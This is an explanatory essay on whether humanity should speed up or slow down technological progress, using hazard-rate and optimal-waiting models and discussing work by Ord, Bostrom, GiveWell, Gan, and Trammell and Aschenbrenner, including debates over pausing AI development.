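# Should humanity speed up or slow down technology? Independent obstacles and the choice of pace

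## What speeding up or slowing down means, and how risk over time is counted

New technology removes some dangers to humanity and creates others. Vaccines protect people from plagues, but the same biology may one day let someone design a plague. Philosophers and economists therefore disagree about whether humanity would have a better chance of surviving in the long run if technology advanced faster or slower than it does now. This debate is part of the study of existential risk, which concerns threats to humanity's whole future.

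Suppose a society has large nuclear arsenals and faces a small chance each year of a war it would not survive. Its scientists expect that in a few decades they will develop a technology that would make such a war far less likely but could destroy the society if mishandled. Developing it sooner would mean fewer years under the threat of war but less time to learn how the technology might go wrong. Whether the society should hurry or wait depends on how large each danger is and how delay would affect each one.

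### Faster in what sense

People who argue for faster progress may mean a temporary speedup or a lasting one, in one field of research or in all of them.

A spurt produces a one-off jump forward, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls an advancement in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. Every later stage of development then arrives a fixed time earlier than it otherwise would, say a year. Progress could run unusually fast for a while and then return to its old rate, and the year's lead would remain. Ord reckons that gaining even one year might take something like a year's work by everyone now alive.

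Ord calls a lasting rise in the growth rate a speed-up, and it puts a society further and further ahead of its old timetable. In his example, a society achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010, so its lead grows from one year to ten. The agricultural and industrial revolutions look like much larger speed-ups, but Ord doubts that the agricultural revolution was one, because people took up farming independently in at least five parts of the world. If farming was coming anyway, those who started early only made it come sooner, which is an advancement.

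Changes of pace vary in breadth as well as duration. A government can speed up one technology alone, for instance by paying for vaccine research while discouraging work that makes pathogens easier to engineer. That changes the order in which technologies arrive. Bringing protective technologies forward relative to dangerous ones is usually called differential technological development. Uniform acceleration makes all technologies arrive sooner but in the same order. According to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Nick Beckstead drew a related distinction in 2013 between speeding up development and "trajectory changes", which alter where humanity is heading and include any reduction in existential risk.

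Uniform acceleration of technology matters only because some processes would not speed up with it. If wars, accidents, asteroid strikes and human thought all sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. The chance of a nuclear war in a given year may depend on that year's weapons and politics and not on how quickly laboratories are working. In that case, a faster society passes through fewer such years before reaching a given level of technology. But the growth of understanding may also not speed up with technology, if it depends on experience that takes years to gather, and then a faster society reaches each danger knowing less. Much of the disagreement about pace is about which of these processes would speed up with technology.

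Slowing down can take several forms. A delay is the reverse of an advancement, so everything after it arrives a fixed time later. A slow-down lowers the rate of progress, so the lag keeps growing. A pause holds technology at its current level for a set period, after which progress resumes at the old rate. This causes a delay and also determines the level of technology at which society waits. Permanent stagnation is a pause that never ends. People who call for a pause seldom want permanent stagnation, and an argument against one may not apply to the other. A pause in a single field, such as artificial intelligence, also changes the order in which technologies arrive, because all the others keep advancing.

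### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses nearly this definition in its economic model. The second part of the definition covers outcomes that leave people alive. When Andy Fitch interviewed Ord about his book *The Precipice* (2020), Ord gave two examples: a collapse so thorough that the survivors could never be more than foragers, and a worldwide totalitarian regime from which humanity could never get free. A disaster that killed billions of people would not count if civilisation recovered.

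The hazard rate is the chance of such a catastrophe per unit of time, given that humanity has survived so far. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative risk of that period. If h(t) is the hazard rate at time t, the chance of surviving from now until time T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt),

that is, the number e raised to the power of minus the cumulative risk. To get through a century a society must get through each of its years in turn, so its chance of survival is a hundred yearly chances multiplied together, and the exponential turns that long product into a sum. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year for 100 years, the cumulative risk is 0.1 and the chance of survival is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. Ten years at 1% a year would give the same answer.

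Cumulative risk is not itself a probability, and it can rise above 1. If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year for a thousand years, the cumulative risk would reach 1 and the chance of survival would be about 37%. After ten thousand years, the chance of survival would be less than one in 20,000. Permanent stagnation at any level of technology that carries some risk is therefore almost certain to end in catastrophe, because the yearly danger, even if small, never shrinks. A pause adds much less risk, and the amount depends on the hazard rate when it happens. Ten years of waiting at 0.1% a year adds 0.01 to the cumulative risk, which lowers the chance of survival by about 1%. Ten years at 1% a year lowers it by nearly 10%.

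These figures are all estimates. Nobody can observe how often existential catastrophes happen to humanity, since the first would also be the last. In the interview with Fitch, Ord accepts that estimates of these risks have to rest on the best available evidence and on reasoning ahead of experience, which is less certain than counting outcomes over hundreds of trials. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* is an exchange of letters in which Jason Crawford and Clara Collier disagree about whether such risks can be estimated at all. Crawford, who writes for the movement that promotes technological progress, reports that its members tend to refuse to give probabilities where there are too many unknown unknowns. Collier answers that arguments about advanced AI start from existing technologies and cover only the coming years or decades, so the risk is hard to estimate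 but not unknowable. Although the survival formula cannot supply the numbers, it can be useful even to someone who distrusts all of them, because it shows which quantities matter and whether increasing each one raises or lowers the chance of survival.

### State risk and transition risk

A state risk builds up for as long as the world remains in some condition. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of asteroids. Unless someone learns to deflect them, a large one is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. Nuclear arsenals also pose a state risk, because a war or a false alarm could set them off in any year that countries keep them.

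A transition risk comes from taking a step, such as introducing a new technology. The standard example is the creation of very capable AI. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord imagines a starker one, a weapon like the nuclear bomb but more destructive and much easier to obtain, whose discovery soon leads to extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to have originated the distinction, uses "step risk" for what Ord calls "transition risk", as *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out.

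Both kinds of risk fit into one calculation. A step with a 10% chance of catastrophe multiplies the chance of survival by 0.9, which is the same as adding about 0.105 to the cumulative risk. Suppose the nuclear-armed society spends a century at 0.1% a year and then takes such a step, after which it is safe. Its chance of survival is 0.905 × 0.9, or about 81%. If it jumps ahead by a decade and takes the step after 90 years, it avoids ten years of state risk, and its chance rises to about 82%, provided that taking the step sooner doesn't make it more dangerous. Those who want to go slowly doubt this condition, because ten more years of study might have lowered the 10%.

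The two kinds of risk also respond differently when progress skips ahead. In Ord's account, a year's advancement moves the hazard curve for state risk a year to the left, so society never faces the skipped year's hazard. For transition risk, it moves the survival curve itself. Society still has to carry out that year's dangerous experiments, only earlier and closer together, so the total risk is unchanged if each experiment is as risky as before. This is why Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that speed reduces state risk under weak conditions but has no settled effect on transition risk.

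A technology can involve both a step and a state. The first release of an engineered pathogen is a step, while a world in which many people know how to make one is a state, and the same research could lead to both. Human activities can also create lasting risks, as with nuclear arsenals, whose risk still accumulates year by year. This is a reason to be wary of the EA Forum entry's inference that transitions pose most existential risk because human activities do.

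### The time of perils

If the hazard rate is high today, a long future is possible only if the rate later falls far. Many writers on the subject believe it will. The time of perils hypothesis is that risk is high now and will drop to a very low level if humanity survives the present period. Ord, who holds a version of this hypothesis, dates the start of the dangerous period to the atomic bomb. He described that period to Fitch as a narrow ledge that humanity has to walk along, rather than a cliff edge it could back away from.

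How the hazard rate declines makes a large difference. Suppose it is 0.1% a year in the coming century and halves in each century after that. The cumulative risk is then 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which never exceeds 0.2, and humanity has about an 82% chance of surviving indefinitely. If the rate instead stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has practically no chance of doing so. The evidence for a decline is therefore important, but it is contested. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, whose argument for speed depends on risk eventually falling, concede that writers have mostly asserted that it will without much defence, a criticism they credit to the philosopher David Thorstad.

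### Where the debate came from

Modern arguments for slowing growth go back at least to 1972, when the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with the world's long-term problems, published *The Limits to Growth*. Separately, the philosopher Derek Parfit stressed the importance of the idea of a uniquely dangerous period in 1984. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the idea famous in the 1990s, arguing that humanity's technology was advancing faster than its wisdom. Bostrom introduced differential technological development in 2002 and distinguished state risks from step risks in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

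In the following years a movement formed around the opposite worry, that progress had become too slow. Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen named it "progress studies" in 2019. According to Crawford, some members joined because they saw the gains of the last few centuries and wanted them to continue, and others because they noticed that technological and economic progress had slowed over the last fifty years or so. Ord, who calls himself an advocate for progress, replied in June 2024 that the usual argument for advancing progress leaves out whether doing so would also bring humanity's end sooner.

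By then the argument had moved to AI. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause in AI development. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asked when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In many cases he favours developing it quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

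This debate has produced three positions. The first is that humanity should generally move faster, to reach a safer condition sooner and so spend less time exposed to danger. The second is that humanity should move more slowly, at least towards the most dangerous technologies, to understand them before they arrive. The third is that overall speed matters less than the order in which technologies arrive, and that protective ones should come first.

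## A model of independent obstacles: passing them sooner or studying them longer

Two small models compare, on one scale, the gain from spending less time in danger with the gain from having more time to study. The arrival model counts the obstacles a society meets before reaching a given level of technology. The study model calculates the best amount of time to spend preparing for a single dangerous step. Both use illustrative numbers, which were chosen to keep the arithmetic short and are not estimates of real risks.

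### Two meanings of "independent"

An obstacle is independent of the pace of technology if it arrives at the same rate however fast research moves. Large asteroids are an example. Engineered pathogens depend on the pace, because they arrive once biology reaches a certain level, which happens sooner with faster research.

Obstacles are independent of one another if the chance of failing each one stays the same regardless of what happens with the others. Obstacles can be independent of technology without being independent of one another, and vice versa. A giant volcanic eruption and a war over food could both happen in any year, whatever the state of technology, but the eruption would make the war more likely. An asteroid strike and an engineered plague have little to do with each other, but only the plague requires technology.

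Both models assume that obstacles are independent, so the chances of getting past each one multiply, as yearly chances of survival do. Real obstacles may well be correlated, for instance because one careless government mishandles several of them.

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* raises a different worry about this assumption, using Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, some of them deadly. If the draws are independent, no earlier draw can make a later one safer, so technology could never reduce the risks still to come. This objection applies fully to the arrival model, where a society that has survived nine obstacles is no better at surviving the tenth, but less to the study model, where a successful step ends other dangers.

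### Counting the obstacles on the way

Suppose that some obstacles arrive at an average rate of a per year. Call them calendar obstacles. Technological obstacles arrive at an average rate of b per unit of technology gained. A society that has to cover X units of technology at a speed of v units per year will take X/v years, and on average it will meet

aX/v + bX

obstacles along the way. The speed v appears only in the first term. Going faster reduces the number of calendar obstacles and leaves the number of technological ones as it was.

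Let X be 100 units, a be 0.02, b be 0.03, and the speed be one unit per year. The journey takes a century, and the society meets on average two calendar obstacles and three technological ones. If it has a 5% chance of failing each, the cumulative risk is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 and the chance of survival is exp(−0.25), or about 78%. (Exactly five obstacles would give 0.95⁵, which is slightly lower, at 77.4%. The difference arises because the number of obstacles varies, and a lucky run with few of them helps more than an equally unlucky run hurts.)

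At double the speed, the society meets one calendar obstacle on average instead of two. Its chance of survival rises to about 82% if nothing else changes. But it has half as long to prepare for the technological obstacles, so it may fail them more often. If q is the new chance of failing each technological obstacle, the two speeds give the same chance of survival when 0.05 + 3q = 0.25. Doubling the speed therefore helps only if q stays below about 6.7%.

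Halving the speed is harder to justify because it adds a hundred years to the journey, while doubling the speed saves only fifty. At half speed, the society meets four calendar obstacles, which add 0.20 to the cumulative risk. To keep the society as safe as before, the three technological obstacles can add no more than 0.05, so the chance of failing each would have to drop from 5% to about 1.7%.

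The benefit of speed is also limited, because even a society that arrived instantly would face the three technological obstacles. If haste raised the chance of failing each one above 8.3%, no amount of speed could make up for the added risk.

Whether a small change of pace improves survival depends on the ratio of the two risks. In this example, calendar obstacles contribute 0.10 to the cumulative risk and technological ones 0.15. Going 1% faster therefore improves survival if it raises the chance of failing a technological obstacle by less than two-thirds of 1% of its present value. If that chance were inversely proportional to the time available for study, a 1% speedup would raise it by about 1%, so slowing down would be better. The best pace would be about 18% slower than the original one. This would raise survival by less than half a percentage point, whereas doubling the speed would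 cut it to about 70%.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) presents a closely related model in which the hazards vary with the level of technology instead of staying constant. Gan multiplies the state hazard at each level by the time spent there, sums the results, and adds the step hazard of moving between levels. A slower path raises the total from state hazards but doesn't change the total from step hazards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat state risk in the same way. They also point to Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, in which every experiment carries a fixed risk, as each technological obstacle does here before we adjust for haste.

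Some dangers depend on both the date and the level of technology, and these can reverse the usual effect of speed on state risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard rate equals the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor of 1/(1 + t)², where t is the number of years from now. The safety factor represents policies and tools that improve with time, no matter how fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk over all future time is 2, and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t) to the power of 1.5, the cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. No single step in this example is dangerous, but faster growth brings society to riskier levels of technology before its protections are ready.

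### An early calculation

*Differential technological development* (2015), a post by the charity evaluator GiveWell, contains an early numerical version of the trade-off between exposure and preparation. The post came out of work on which areas of science a donor might want to speed up. It concerns advanced AI, which might be dangerous in itself but could also protect people from other threats.

The figures came from a survey of participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including five percentage points from advanced AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe AI would make those risks negligible. Under these assumptions, each year sooner that AI arrived would remove about 0.16 points of other risk. Five years would remove about 0.8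 points, so the speedup would lower the total risk unless it raised the risk from AI above about 5.8%.

GiveWell offered one way to think about whether five years less preparation would do that. If 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, each year would remove 0.125 points on average. That is less than the 0.16 points that each year of exposure adds, so hurrying would be safer. But if research cut the remaining risk by the same proportion every year, the first year would remove about 0.17 points, just enough to offset the added exposure, while the third would remove too little. A delay of a year or two would then be very slightly safer than none.

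The result also depends on how the risk from AI compares with all other risks combined. If the two are equal, a one-year speedup leaves total risk unchanged when it raises the risk from AI by 1.2% of its value. If AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else together, an increase of 0.12% is enough to cancel the benefit. Brian Tomasik, who commented on the post, put the ratio close to ten and concluded from the model that speeding up AI was still inadvisable. GiveWell called the net effect unclear. It had little confidence in the survey, whose participants were probably more worried than most people. It also noted that the participants must already have assumed something about when AI would arrive and how well prepared people would be when they gave their 5% estimate.

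### When to stop studying

The study model replaces GiveWell's averages with a curve. Suppose a society faces a constant state risk of λ per year, and one dangerous step would end it. Let T be the research time, meaning the number of years the society studies the step before taking it, and let p(T) be the chance of failing the step after that much study. The chance of survival is

S(T) = exp(−λT)(1 − p(T)).

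The first factor is the chance of lasting until the step, and it shrinks as the wait grows. The second is the chance of getting through the step, which grows as research reduces p. To find the best wait, set the derivative of S to zero. The derivative is exp(−λT) multiplied by −λ(1 − p) − p′, where p′ is the rate at which p changes, so the best wait satisfies

−p′/(1 − p) = λ.

The left-hand side is the proportion by which another year of research raises the chance of getting through the step. The right-hand side is the proportion by which another year of waiting lowers the society's chance of survival. The society should keep studying while the gain is larger than the loss, and act when they are equal. Bostrom credits a 2021 model by Binder with this timing rule, and Gan uses a version of it to value a month's pause.

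Suppose the step carries a 10% risk today and research reduces this exponentially, so that after T years of study the risk is p = 0.1·exp(−T/50), halving about every 35 years. Let the state risk be 0.1% a year. The first year of study removes about 0.2 percentage points of risk from the step and adds about 0.09 points through exposure to the state risk, so it is worth the delay. Later years remove less, because less risk remains. After about 37 years, when the risk of the step is down to 4.8%, another year of study would add as much risk as it removes. If the society takes the step then, its chance of survival is 91.8%, compared with 90.0% if it acts at once and 89.3% if it waits for a century.

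Any wait between 20 and 60 years gives a chance of survival above 91%, so the exact date matters little within that range. But a wait of about 88 years is no better than not waiting.

| State risk per year | Best wait | Risk of the step by then | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 150 years | 0.5% | 98.0% |
| 0.05% | 71 years | 2.4% | 94.2% |
| 0.1% | 37 years | 4.8% | 91.8% |
| 0.2% | 5 years | 9.1% | 90.0% |
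| 0.3% | none | 10% | 90.0% |

The best waiting time shortens quickly as the state risk rises, and above about 0.22% a year it is zero. At that rate, even the first year of study, which is the most productive, adds as much risk as it removes.

The step's initial risk affects how long the society should wait, but not the level of risk at which it should act. If the step began with a 90% risk instead of 10%, and research reduced it at the same proportional rate, the society should wait about 147 years, until the risk reached the same 4.8%. Its chance of survival would be 82%, compared with 10% if it acted at once. This fits the finding of *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that delaying superintelligent AI tends to lower total risk if the risk from the AI is high relative to the sum of the other risks. But a higher risk favors a longer wait only because it usually leaves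 more for research to remove. If the step had a 50% risk that no research could reduce, there would be no reason to wait.

The best wait is longest at intermediate research speeds. Take a state risk of 0.1% a year and a 10% step. If research worked five times faster, so that the 50 in the formula became 10, the best wait would fall to about 23 years, because the society would soon have most of the benefit. If research worked at half the original speed, the best wait would also fall, to about 10 years, because each year of study would achieve so little. The longest waits, about 38 years, come at speeds between these two. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his model of when to launch superintelligence, where both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch. His waits are mostly much shorter because his background hazard is each living person's own risk of dying, which is far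 higher than usual estimates of extinction risk.

The exponential curve is a guess. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it should rise roughly with the logarithm of the resources they put in. Each doubling of resources then adds about the same amount to that chance. Suppose that ten years of work have already gone into the step, and that, as before, its risk starts at 10% and initially falls by 0.2 percentage points a year. Under the logarithmic rule, the best wait is about 12 years instead of 37, and the chance of survival is 90.5%. Two people who agree about today's risk and what next year's research will achieve could therefore still disagree by decades about how long to wait, because they expect returns to diminish at different rates.

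### Several steps and one workforce

Most people who worry about new technology expect more than one dangerous step. Suppose the society faces three, each with the same 10% risk and the same exponential curve. The state risk of 0.1% a year ends only when the society has passed all three. It studies them for T years and then takes them together. If it takes them immediately, its chance of survival is 0.9³, or 72.9%.

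If three teams study the steps in parallel, each at full strength, every year of waiting reduces all three risks while adding only one year's exposure. The best wait rises to about 90 years. By then each step carries a risk of only 1.6%, and the chance of survival is about 87%.

A society with only one workforce has to divide it among the three steps. If each step gets a third of the researchers and progresses a third as fast, the best wait is about 111 years, each step still carries a risk of 4.8%, and the chance of survival is only about 77%. The wait is exactly three times the 37 years for a single step, because dividing the workforce three ways takes as long as working through three problems one after another.

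The loss is smaller if small teams are more productive per person than large ones. Suppose a team's progress is proportional to the square root of its size, so a third of the workforce makes about 58% of full progress. The best wait then hardly changes, at about 110 years, but the chance of survival rises to 82%.

The society might also do better by taking the steps one at a time, with the whole workforce working on each in turn. If each successful step removed a third of the state risk, waits of 37, 57 and 90 years before the three steps would give the society a survival chance of about 82%, even if small teams had no advantage.

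These examples show an asymmetry between hurrying and studying. State risks add up, so each year saved is one year less in which a war, an asteroid or an accident could end everything. If we faced a single state risk of 0.05% a year, it would be worth waiting 71 years before taking a step that ended it. If we faced five unrelated risks of that size, they would total 0.25% a year, and it would not be worth waiting at all before a step that ended all five.

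Research usually does not add up in this way. Learning how to contain a pathogen does little to make an AI system safe, and neither helps much to deflect an asteroid. When one workforce divides its time among the steps, adding dangerous steps lengthens the total wait but does not make a year of study worth more relative to a year of exposure. The limit above which no wait is worthwhile stays at 0.22% a year, whether there are three steps or thirty. With three full-strength teams, it would be 0.67% a year.

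Some work helps with many obstacles at once. *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (Beckstead, 2013) contrasts work on particular challenges with work on humanity's capacity to deal with a broad range of them. Better ways of making decisions in an emergency, for example, would add to that capacity. A year of such work can reduce the risk of several steps, which brings a society with one workforce closer to the case of three full-strength teams.

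Within a single field, the benefit may spread further. In Gan's model of AI development, safety knowledge lowers the hazard from every later AI system, while it operates and while developers advance to the next one. Gan's scenario covers the 18 months from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. Pausing for a year at the start, while safety research continues at its usual share of computing power, adds only 0.018 to the cumulative risk, because the first system is the least dangerous. The knowledge gained cuts the cumulative risk of everything afterwards from 1.386 to 0.493, so the overall probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%.

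Both percentages are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce the 40%, so they are not evidence that such a pause would work so well. The scenario does illustrate why the timing of a pause matters. A society that stops before the dangerous systems exist loses little with each month of waiting, and it can apply what it learns to all the systems that follow.

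### What decides the answer

The state risk in the stopping rule should include only the risk that the step would remove, because the society will face any remaining danger whether it waits or not. GiveWell raised this point about nuclear weapons, which people could still use after advanced AI arrives. In the study model, if the step removed only half of a state risk of 0.1% a year, the relevant risk would be 0.05%, and the best wait would rise from 37 years to 71. Someone who expects a technology to end most other dangers should therefore want it much sooner than someone who expects it to end only one, even if they agree on how dangerous the world is now.

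A second quantity, and perhaps the hardest to find out, is the rate at which research is reducing the risk of the step. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of AI safety research removes. Counting researchers or papers is not enough, because the rule depends on how much the probability of catastrophe falls. The number of steps also matters, as does whether the same people have to study them all.

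In the arrival model, the effect of changing the overall pace of technology also depends on the balance between calendar obstacles and technological ones, and on how much haste affects the chance of failing. Haste would have little effect on that chance if understanding grew as fast as technology.

The assumption most likely to mislead is that state risk is constant. GiveWell gives the example of atomically precise manufacturing, a hypothetical technology for building things atom by atom, which might bring dangers of its own. If it were due in 2060 and advanced AI in 2050, bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce exposure to those dangers, because AI would arrive first either way. Delaying AI until 2055 would add no exposure for the same reason, but delaying it until 2070 would add ten years.

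The stopping rule can also give the wrong answer if progress in safety research is uneven, as it may be. Suppose research does nothing for ten years and then produces a breakthrough that halves the 10% risk. A society that looked only at the first year would see no gain from waiting and would act at once, with a 90% chance of survival. If it waited for the breakthrough, it would have a 94% chance. The rule finds the best wait only if the gain from research declines steadily. Otherwise, the society has to compare its chance of survival for every possible wait.

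Bostrom thinks AI safety research will progress unevenly in this way. Before an advanced system exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess which lessons will carry over. Once it exists, they can study it directly and perhaps use it to help with the work. He therefore expects very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then a long slowdown as the easier problems run out. He prefers fast development followed by a brief pause largely because of that initial burst. The plan depends on being able to stop once the system exists, and on the system being fairly safe to study.

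Finally, in both models the chance of failure is known. In practice, research is partly meant to discover how dangerous a step is, which can be valuable even when it makes the step no safer. Suppose the step with an average risk of 10% is equally likely to be mild, with a 1% risk, or severe, with a 19% risk. A society that cannot tell which it faces should wait 37 years, as before, and has a 91.8% chance of survival. If it could learn the answer from a perfect test at the start, it would take the mild step at once and wait about 69 years before the severe one, raising its chance of survival to about 94%. In Bostrom's version, the tests are often wrong and are repeated as the research goes on. He finds that the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing, so the best date cannot be fixed in advance. He adds that the tests are worth much less if the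 people in charge are unwilling or unable to act on the results.

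## The case for speed: less time in danger and more wealth for safety

People who want faster progress often start from dangers that nobody has thought of yet. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch proposes two maxims, that problems are inevitable and that problems are soluble. Nobody can know what people will discover in the future, so nobody can list the problems ahead. A society can't take precautions against a danger it has never imagined, so it can only build up its general ability to solve problems. For Deutsch, that ability consists of knowledge and wealth, where wealth means the range of physical changes people can bring about. He argues that a society that stops adding to them will eventually meet a problem it can't solve. The title of a 2009 post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Why safety is not safe*, expresses a similar idea.

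Asteroids fit this argument well, because people in 1800 could not have deflected one however careful they were. In the arrival model, a faster society met fewer calendar obstacles but was no better at getting past each one. If Deutsch is right, it should also be better at getting past them. Suppose that doubling the speed also cut the chance of failing a calendar obstacle from 5% to 4%. The society could then tolerate a 7.0% chance of failing each technological obstacle, up from 6.7%. The improvement is small because at that speed the society meets only one calendar obstacle on average.

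The argument is weaker for dangers that new knowledge creates. People usually learn to handle a technology by making mistakes with it, but an existential catastrophe leaves nobody to learn from the mistake. Even if a problem is soluble, someone still has to find the solution in time.

### Less time at each level of technology

Trammell and Aschenbrenner formalize part of the case for speed. In their first model, the hazard rate δ(A) depends only on the level of technology, A. It is the net effect of everything people can do at that level, from engineering pathogens to making vaccines against them.

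To find the cumulative risk, they add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years:

∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA.

The left-hand side is the area under the hazard curve. On the right, dA/dt is the speed of progress, and dividing by it converts each small advance in technology into the time it takes. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2% a year over a range of technology that takes 30 years to cross. That range adds 0.06 to the cumulative risk. At double the speed, the crossing takes 15 years and adds 0.03. Speed helps in this way whether the hazard is rising or falling.

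If the cumulative risk over the whole future is finite, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely, and moving through any range of technology levels faster raises that chance. If the cumulative risk is infinite, catastrophe is certain at the current pace, and speeding up can't make it more likely. Permanent stagnation at a positive hazard rate always makes the cumulative risk infinite.

A lasting speed-up can sometimes turn certain catastrophe into a chance of surviving indefinitely. Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and halves whenever technology doubles. If technology grows each year by a fixed amount, equal to 2% of today's level, the hazard rate falls so slowly that the cumulative risk grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain. If technology instead grows by a compound 2% a year, the cumulative risk is 0.05 and humanity has a 95% chance of surviving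 indefinitely.

But a catastrophe that is certain to happen may still be very distant. In the slower version of this example, the chance of survival takes about 52 million years to fall to one half. In 2019, Aschenbrenner presented an early draft of the theory in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, and a commenter asked whether the expected number of lives mattered more than the chance of surviving for ever. Aschenbrenner answered that futures in which humanity survives for a very long time are dramatically more valuable than any in which catastrophe is inevitable, though he wanted to think more about long futures that do eventually end. Anyone content with 52 million years has less reason to hurry than the theory implies. In the paper itself, Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that when catastrophe is inevitable, acceleration can bring it closer.

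The gain in technology also has to last. If a boom pushes technology ahead and a slump then returns it to its old timetable, society spends extra time at the higher level without skipping any stage. When the hazard is rising with technology, such a boom adds to the cumulative risk. Going backwards is no safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its 1924 condition. The hazard rate might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

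Another commenter on the 2019 post compared the question to whether to walk or run in the rain, then imagined raindrops suspended in the air. State risk is like ordinary rain, and transition risk in its simplest form is like the suspended drops, because a runner hits as many of them as a walker does.

### Why wealth might bring safety

The argument so far doesn't show that advanced technology will be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that someone who relied on their first model alone would be speeding up on "blind hope" that risk eventually falls. In their second model, risk might fall because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more and have much to lose from a catastrophe, so they should be willing to give up more for safety. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), getting rich sooner could therefore mean fewer dangerous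 years in total, even if some of those years were more dangerous. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Stagnation is the real risk* (2020), Aschenbrenner adds that growth can change what people value even if it doesn't make them happier.

In the second model, A stands for the most that society could consume with its technology, and x for the fraction it actually consumes. Society gives up the rest for safety, by banning dangerous methods of production or by paying for services such as pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

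δ = δ̄A^α x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant. In the numerical illustration, α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling technology then doubles the hazard rate if the fraction consumed stays the same, while halving the fraction consumed cuts the hazard rate to a quarter. A society whose technology doubled could therefore go on consuming the same amount as before, put the whole gain into safety, and end up with half the hazard rate.

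This is possible only because β is larger than α. Otherwise, the hazard rate would not fall even if every gain went into safety. It could fall only if consumption shrank towards zero, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

A planner chooses x at every moment to maximise people's expected wellbeing. The planner may care little about the distant future. The illustration uses a discount rate of 2% a year, so wellbeing a century from now counts about 14% as much as wellbeing today.

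The planner's choice depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Each doubling of consumption divides the value of one more unit by 2^γ, so the next unit is worth half as much when γ = 1 and about 35% as much when γ = 1.5.

While society is poor, extra consumption is worth more than the safety it would buy, so the planner gives up nothing. The hazard rate then rises with technology. Above a certain level of wealth it becomes worth making sacrifices, and from then on the planner chooses x so that

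C^(1−γ) = βδv,

where C is consumption and v is the expected value of civilisation's future. The left-hand side is the benefit of a small proportional increase in consumption. The right-hand side is its cost, because the same proportional increase in x raises the hazard rate β times as much, and a catastrophe would destroy v.

Rearranging this gives δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv), which shows why humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. In that case, wellbeing has a ceiling, so the value of the future levels off as society gets richer, while the benefit of consuming more keeps shrinking. At γ = 1.5, quadrupling consumption eventually halves the hazard rate. The hazard rate falls exponentially, so the cumulative risk is finite.

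If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow to keep the cumulative risk from growing without limit. If γ is below 1, the benefit of consuming more grows as fast as the value of the future, so the planner never has enough reason to bring the hazard rate close to zero, and the rate settles at a constant level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies to support a value of γ above 1. But those studies concern ordinary differences in consumption, and the argument works only if the same pattern holds for societies far richer than any that has existed.

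The hazard rate therefore first rises and then falls as society gets richer. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed it for income inequality. Others later applied it to pollution, which often rises as a country industrialises and falls once its people are rich enough to make clean air a priority.

### What a ten-year leap would achieve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their illustration in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treat the present as year 75. Technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year, a figure they take from Nicholas Stern's 2007 work on the economics of climate change. It rises for about another 25 years, to roughly 0.17%, then falls. In this illustration, humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%.

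Suppose technology jumps ahead by ten years. Society skips a decade in which the hazard rate would have averaged about 0.11%, so the cumulative risk falls by about 0.011 and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

Over the next 15 years, however, the leap raises the chance of a catastrophe from about 1.7% to about 2.1%, because society is already further up the curve. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether this creates an "illusion of risky growth". People would see the world becoming more dangerous and might conclude that growth had lowered humanity's chances of survival, when in the long run it had raised them. They also point out that this reverses the usual connection between patience and caution, because someone who cares mainly about the next few years has a reason to slow technology down, while someone who cares about the distant future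 does not.

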